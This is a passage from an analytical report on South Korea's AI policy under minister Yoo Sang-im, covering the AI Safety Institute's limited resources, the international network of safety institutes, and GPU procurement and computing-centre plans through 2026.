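| United Kingdom | about 200, over 100 of them technical | not given | about 121.6 |

The staff numbers exaggerate the gap, because the Korean figure covers a single office and the British one a whole institute. The budgets are easier to compare, and Britain's is almost 14 times Korea's. The Korean institute also has only five GPU servers, two of them rented, which Lee's office considers too few to test the largest models properly. Testing agents makes the shortage worse, because testers have to run long tasks many times. Kim's answer is to leave part of the work to specialised private firms, because judging whether a model helps to make dangerous chemicals takes different expertise from judging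 whether it makes teenagers addicted.

Lee wants the Assembly to amend the AI Basic Act to give the institute its own budget and control over hiring. This would make it easier for the institute to recruit people and publish unwelcome results, but would not by itself give it access to a foreign company's unreleased model.

Agreements with foreign companies might give the institute access to their models. The ministry signed one with Google DeepMind in April 2026 and one with Anthropic on 18 June, and the institute signed one with OpenAI on 17 June. They cover shared testing methods, safety tests in Korean and attempts to make agents misbehave. Five months later Kim still named access to models as a problem, so the agreements evidently do not guarantee it.

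The institute's work has nonetheless moved towards more serious risks. Jeong Hyeon-jeong (2026), who visited it for *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다*, describes tests of new Korean and foreign models for abilities relevant to cybersecurity and national security, and tests of how agents act on their own.

### Yoo in Paris

Yoo's plans for the institute abroad centred on the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which ten members (nine countries and the European Union) had launched in San Francisco on 20 November 2024. The United States held the chair, and the members were to choose a vice-chair at the AI Action Summit in Paris the following February. Days before the summit, when Korea's own institute was only ten weeks old, Yoo said that Korea would propose taking over the network's leadership (Choonsik Yoo, 2025, *South Korea seeks to lead global AI safety institute network, minister says*).

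Yoo led the Korean delegation. The Koreans attending included the head of Naver, Samsung Electronics' chief technology officer and Bae, then at LG AI Research, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung, Naver executives to attend AI Action Summit in Paris next week*.

On 10 February he spoke in a session on competitiveness and sustainability. He warned that the world's AI systems already used as much electricity as a whole country, and cited studies suggesting that their consumption could grow tenfold. His remedy was AI chips that use less power, which Korea was developing and the government wanted to install in its planned computing centre.

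More efficient chips may not reduce total electricity consumption. The Asia Business Daily's *Power Consumption May Increase Up to 10 Times with AI* brings up the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently can raise demand for it. If a new chip halves the electricity per calculation and operators respond by running three times as many calculations, consumption rises by half. Efficient chips would still let Korea do more with the power it has, which is a good reason to develop them, though not the one Yoo gave.

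Yoo also met a White House science official, the European Commission's vice-president for technology and Singapore's digital minister. The Asia Business Daily's *At AI Summit, Korea Raises Low-Power Technology Issue* lists mutual recognition of standards among the topics discussed, which fits Kim's hope for easier access to the European market.

Korea then joined about 60 countries, including China, in a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain did not sign. The text, which the Prime Minister of Canada published, gives priority to the public interest and to narrowing digital divides.

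The Paris summit did little for safety as the institute's remit defines it. In Seoul nine months earlier, AI companies had promised to publish safety frameworks in time for Paris, but the French programme included no follow-up. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, calls the Paris summit a setback for managing AI risks. Korea had co-hosted the Seoul summit, so Yoo was well placed to ask about the companies' promises, but the reports of his speech and meetings do not mention that he did.

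### What became of the network

Korea did not get the leadership. Slides from the Korea AI Safety Institute show that the chair was still undecided in July 2025, the month Yoo left office. They also list the United States, Britain, Singapore and Japan, but not Korea, as leading the members' joint work on testing methods.

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, made Britain the coordinator and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, removing "safety" from its name. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) places this in a wider trend. The UK government explained the change as a closer focus on the science of evaluation, and its announcement mentions Korea only as a member. Within the previous year, Yoo Sang-im, who wanted to lead the network, had described safety as the condition for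 everything else.

The narrower task may suit Korea, since institutes can agree on how to run a test even when their governments disagree about regulation. The network met in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a large machine-learning conference, and completed its first guidance on good practice at about the same time, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, which has also dropped "safety" from its name. In October the Japanese and Korean institutes held their first joint technical workshop, with 30 participants over two days, as Akinai Kanehiro (2026) reported in *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合*. Kim wants other countries to accept Korean test results, so that companies need not repeat similar tests in every market.

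The institute still describes itself on its website as a hub for the Asia-Pacific region. Japan, with about nine times the budget, has a stronger claim to that role. *AI 위험 검증하는 나라로* (Kim Dong-won, 2026) discusses a newer idea, that Korea could test American and Chinese models if the two powers cannot inspect each other's. Both governments would have to trust the results, and China might hesitate to trust an ally of the United States. Developers would also have to open their most advanced models to an institute that had six people to test them in September 2026.

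## How Korea should compete in AI

Yoo's main worry about Korean AI companies was their shortage of GPUs, which also limits the institute's tests on a far smaller scale. He wanted the state to buy chips quickly and in bulk, and expected private investment to follow.

### The race for third place

At the National AI Committee's first meeting, in September 2024, Yoon declared that Korea would become one of the top three AI powers, and Yoo outlined the strategy, according to the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea. In practice, this goal, known as AI G3, means third place. According to the computing plan that Yoo submitted to the committee on 20 February 2025, the United States and China are far ahead, and Korea is in a group with Singapore, Britain and France.

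In the 2024 index by Tortoise Media, a British data firm, Korea came sixth, behind all five of those countries. Daum's *Korean gov't opens AI lab in New York with NYU* (2024) reports that the United States scored 100 and China 53, while the countries from third to tenth scored between 23 and 33. Korea could therefore reach third place with a modest improvement, but it would still have about a third of the American score and could lose that place just as easily.

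Yoo argued that the government must act as a catalyst through public spending because Korean companies cannot spend trillions of won on GPUs as American ones can. He thought 1 trillion won (roughly US$700 million) for AI was reasonable in a national budget of 677 trillion. In his New Year's address for 2025, he also promised tax breaks and looser rules to attract private investment (The Asia Business Daily's *Yoo Sang-im, Minister of Science and ICT, "Doing Our Best"*). The newspaper saw this as a change of direction, since his predecessor had concentrated on developing Korean AI chips.

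On 25 February 2025 he gave the National Assembly's science committee these figures, whose origins are in the plan:

- Korea's 1.3-year lag behind the United States was a March 2024 estimate by IITP, the ministry's agency for funding digital research.
- Korea had about 2,000 H100s, then Nvidia's standard chip for large AI models, in 2023. A survey by the Software Policy & Research Institute had counted 1,961. Meta and Microsoft had about 150,000 each, according to the research firm Omdia.
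- Korea produced 2% of the world's top AI researchers, meaning the best fifth. This is a 2022 figure from MacroPolo, an American think tank.

The Asia Business Daily's *Yoo Sang-im "Korean AI Technology One Year Behind Europe"* also reports that he said Korea was a year behind Europe. Either he or the newspaper probably made a mistake, since IITP estimated that Europe was a year behind the United States, which would put it only about four months ahead of Korea.

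The plan's evidence supports spending on people at least as much as on chips. The plan cites a survey in which 82% of AI companies named a lack of AI staff as a difficulty. Data, investment and the small home market came next, and computing power is not among the four problems the plan lists. One Korean company paid new researchers with doctorates 414 million won a year, while two foreign companies paid over 1.2 billion. More GPUs might persuade some researchers to stay by letting them run larger experiments, but would not reduce the threefold pay gap.

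### Thirty thousand GPUs

The government originally planned to have 30,000 GPUs by 2030. Much of this capacity was to come from the National AI Computing Center, a data centre that the state and private companies would own jointly. In October 2024 Democratic Party lawmaker Lee Jeong-heon asked Yoo whether AI infrastructure needed bold investment. Yoo said that 2030 was too late and that investment should begin within two years, The Asia Business Daily reported. Lee pointed out that the government's budget for lending computing power to companies had fallen from 32.5 billion won in 2022 to 13.2 billion in 2024.

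On 4 February 2025 Yoo called for 15,000 GPUs that year and all 30,000 by the end of 2026, or early 2027 at the latest. The official plan on 20 February was for only 10,000 GPUs in 2025 and another 8,000 by mid-2026 for a research supercomputer, according to The Korea Times' *Gov't to secure 18,000 GPUs by 1st half of 2026* (2025). A ministry official had already explained that the figure of 15,000 depended on a supplementary budget, which the Assembly had not passed.

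By 7 April there was still no such budget, and Yoo warned that almost no GPUs would arrive in 2025. He said that losing nine months would put Korea three years behind and make it almost impossible to catch up by 2030 (The Asia Business Daily). He was pleading with both parties for money, which may have influenced his three-year estimate.

When asked in February for the scientific basis of the 30,000 figure, Yoo said he had heard that ChatGPT was trained on 15,000 GPUs, and suggested that Korea would need about twice as many to make a model (The Asia Business Daily's *Yoo Sang-im "Must Secure 15,000 GPUs Within the Year"*). This is a weak argument. Even if the 15,000 figure is right, ChatGPT came out in 2022 and used older chips than the ones Korea wanted to buy. The number of chips needed also depends on how long they run. According to the plan, Meta trained a model with 405 billion parameters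 (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on about 16,000 H100s in 54 days. If the work divided perfectly, the same job would take about two months with 15,000 H100s and about one month with 30,000, and Yoo did not say why Korea needed the faster option.

The plan has a better argument for its smaller figure of 10,000 GPUs. It assumes that a company needs 2,000 H100s to develop a model and that the state supports ten companies, five in each half of the year. Supporting five companies at a time would therefore take 10,000 H100s, at an estimated cost of 0.8 trillion won. By the same method, 30,000 GPUs would serve thirty companies a year, or provide 6,000 for each of the ten.

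Experts the government consulted disagreed about whether to spread the chips so widely. The head of one Korean AI company predicted that 10,000 GPUs shared among ten firms could produce ten DeepSeeks by the end of the year. A professor wanted a single "pursuit team" with exceptional support, and the director of a research institute wanted the money to go to the most promising firms. Spreading the chips makes sense if nobody can tell which firm will succeed, but concentrating them makes more sense if a competitive model needs far more than 2,000 GPUs.

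### What DeepSeek meant for Korea

DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, alarmed investors in January 2025 with R1, a model that it said matched OpenAI's o1. It had said that training V3, the model R1 was built on, cost under US$6 million. If a company with few chips could do this, Korea might need fewer chips too.

Yoo said DeepSeek had not fundamentally changed the landscape but had given Korean start-ups courage. He thought that about ten Korean models had the potential to become like it, although they were more than 10% less accurate. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Yoo Sang-im "Securing 15,000 GPUs Within This Year"*, he wanted the infrastructure quickly because he expected a fierce contest to build new models. DeepSeek reported using roughly 2,000 chips, supposedly a small number, but the plan says all of Korea had only about that many H100s in 2023.

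Choi Seung-ho, an analyst at a Korean securities firm, thought DeepSeek's success suggested that strong models may not need overwhelming computing resources (Daum's *Why DeepSeek AI is a breakthrough for some, a threat for others*). DeepSeek reported a training cost of $5.576 million at $2 per GPU-hour, or about 2.8 million GPU-hours, which would take 2,000 chips 58 days. At that rate, 30,000 similar chips could train fifteen such models at once and over ninety in a year, far more than Korea could use.

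But the figure covers only the final training run and, as DeepSeek itself said, leaves out earlier research and experiments. Ha Jung-woo, who headed Naver's AI research, made the same point to lawmakers on 4 February. He added that a single failed attempt can cost several billion won, so Korean developers stick to methods that others have already proved (The Asia Business Daily's *Up to 5 Trillion Won Sought*). Asked how much support was needed, he said the more, the better. Naver stood to gain from more support, and later that year the ministry chose Naver's cloud company to run some of the state's GPUs. Ha's argument about failed attempts is still a good one, because a company that can afford only one training run will copy what already works.

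How many chips Korea needs also depends on what it wants them for. Cheaper training means it can build a useful Korean model for hospitals or courts with fewer chips. Cheaper training helps much less with the top-three goal, since rivals can use the same methods on more hardware. Yoo was right that Korea should not stop buying chips because of DeepSeek, but DeepSeek did give him a reason to replace the ChatGPT comparison with a proper estimate.

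On 6 February, two days after his briefing, South Korea blocked DeepSeek on government devices. Lim (2025) reported in *South Korea's government is the latest to block China's DeepSeek* that officials were worried about how it collected users' data. Yoo spent that day in Gwangju, where he visited an AI data centre and discussed DeepSeek with local start-ups. The Asia Business Daily's *Minister of Science and ICT Visits Gwangju AI Cluster* includes no comment from him on the block, and he does not seem to have commented on it elsewhere. The block was compatible with his enthusiasm, since DeepSeek's models are free to download and a start-up can run one on its own computers without sending any data to China.

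Yoo proposed using Korean neural processing units (NPUs), chips designed specifically for AI, alongside Nvidia's GPUs. Some of the 30,000 chips could have been NPUs. The plan aimed for Korean chips to make up half of the computing centre by 2030. This would reduce dependence on a foreign supplier and, as he argued in Paris, save power. It would also make the centre a riskier investment, because most AI software was written for Nvidia's chips.

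### What Korea got

The table compares the main targets of February 2025 with the position in November 2026.

| Target | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| 10,000 GPUs in 2025 | Just over 10,000 for state use, bought in 2025 and distributed by May 2026 |
| 8,000 GPUs in a new supercomputer by mid-2026 | The supercomputer opened on 2 November 2026 |
| 30,000 GPUs by early 2027 (Yoo's own target) | About 21,000 secured, 14,000 more due by early 2027 |
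| Computing centre open in 2027 | Under construction, with completion planned for 2028 |
| Half of the centre's chips Korean by 2030 | No longer a condition for the companies building it |

The supplementary budget passed in May 2025, a month after Yoo's warning. The government's proposal of 15 April had set aside 1.46 trillion won for 10,000 GPUs and the systems to run them, almost twice the February estimate for the chips. In July the ministry chose three cloud companies, NHN, Naver and Kakao, to buy and run about 13,000 GPUs. The companies can use almost 2,700 of them, and the state gets the other 10,456, according to OECD.AI's *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026). Most are B200s, which are roughly twice as fast as H100s. By May 2026 the government had assigned 4,000 to companies and researchers, 3,000 to national projects and 3,000 to teams building Korean foundation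 models (The Asia Business Daily's *Deputy Prime Minister Baek Kyun to Also Serve as AI Strategy Committee Vice Chairman* (2026)). This part of Yoo's plan largely worked, though too late to help companies much in 2025.

The first tender for the computing centre closed at the end of May 2025 without a single bid. The Asia Business Daily's *First Public Call for AI Computing Center Draws Zero Applications* reported that the state was to hold 51% of the joint company and that some firms were waiting to see what the new government would do. The ministry repeated the tender in June on the same terms and again received no bids. Companies feared heavy liabilities and doubted that the centre would make money (The Asia Business Daily's *National AI Computing Center Sees Zero Bids Twice in a Row*). One condition could have forced them to buy out the state's shares. They would have carried much of the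 risk in a company that the state controlled, and the offer of up to 2.5 trillion won in cheap loans did not make up for that risk.

In September, under Bae, the ministry cut the state's stake to below 30% and dropped the buyout condition and the requirement to install Korean NPUs, according to The Asia Business Daily's *National AI Computing Center Reopened for Bids with Government Stake Below 30%*. A consortium led by Samsung SDS, the Samsung group's IT company, then made the only bid. Construction began in Haenam, in the far south-west, on 3 August 2026, and some computing power should be available from a Samsung SDS data centre in 2027, An Se-jun reports. The figure of 15,000 GPUs is only a target, and the partners have not settled how to divide them between public and private users (Money Today's *B200 and 15,000 GPUs also flexible* (2026)).

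Yoo had expected public money to draw in private investment. Private investors backed the centre only after the state gave up control of it and dropped the guaranteed market for Korean chips, which had been one of Yoo's main aims. The centre will still have an area for testing Korean chips and may use those that perform well.

Other private investment did not depend on the centre. On 31 October 2025 NVIDIA (2025) announced that Korea would add over 260,000 of its GPUs, including more than 50,000 each for the government's programme and Samsung Electronics. Yoo had said that Korean companies lacked the capital for purchases on this scale, but he was wrong about the largest ones. His argument holds better for start-ups and universities, which cannot expect to use the GPUs that Samsung buys for its own chip factories.

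Bae also raised the targets to 50,000 state-backed GPUs by 2028 and 200,000 GPUs, including those of private firms, by 2030 (Financial News, *Deputy Prime Minister Bae Kyung-hoon*, 2025). The government is to buy about 35,000 of the 50,000 directly and get the rest through the centre. It had secured about 21,000 by 13 November 2026 (An Se-jun, *배경훈 부총리 "젠슨 황 사임에도 GPU 공급·협력 계속"*, 2026). Jensen Huang had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, and the company assured the ministry that deliveries would continue.

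If the other 14,000 arrive on time, Korea will have passed Yoo's target of 30,000 GPUs by early 2027, roughly when he wanted and without the centre. It will also have more computing power than he asked for, because the new figures are in B200s. The first of Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin chips have also reached Korea (Edaily, *B200 1.9만장·베라 루빈 국내 도입*, 2026). Staying competitive costs far more than the 1 trillion won Yoo defended in 2025. For 2027 the ministry planned to spend about 4 trillion won on 10,000 Vera Rubin GPUs, according to Choi Ho's *정부, GPU 확보전 내년 '베라 루빈' 1만장 올인* (2026). That is about 400 million won per GPU, five times what Yoo's plan allowed for an H100, although each chip does much more.

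### A deputy prime minister for AI

At his April 2025 briefing, with an election two months away, Yoo also asked the next government to raise his ministry to deputy prime minister level. He argued that the ministry was leading national policy on AI, biotechnology and quantum technology, and that its current form was inadequate for that role. He opposed creating a separate ministry for AI.

Ministers often want a higher rank for their ministries, but Yoo did not expect to stay in office long enough to benefit. Rank matters for AI policy because the computing plan alone needed the finance ministry for loans, the industry ministry for electricity and the education ministry for training. A separate ministry could have given AI its full attention, but it would have had to coordinate with the science ministry on research and chips, and setting it up would have taken time that Yoo thought Korea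 did not have.

Lee's government considered the idea. In June 2025 the ministry's planning papers put a new AI policy office in "a dedicated ministry", which The Asia Business Daily's *Promotion-Oriented AI Policies Over Regulation* took as a sign of restructuring. The reorganisation announced on 7 September instead followed Yoo's preference, making the science minister a deputy prime minister for the first time in 17 years and creating an AI policy office inside the existing ministry (The Asia Business Daily's *Deputy Prime Minister for Science and Technology Reinstated After 17 Years* (2025)).

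Bae has since gained more power than Yoo asked for. In May 2026 he also took over day-to-day management of the National AI Strategy Committee, after its standing vice-chairman left to run for the Assembly. This probably speeds up decisions, but it makes the committee a weaker check on the ministry's national AI plan.
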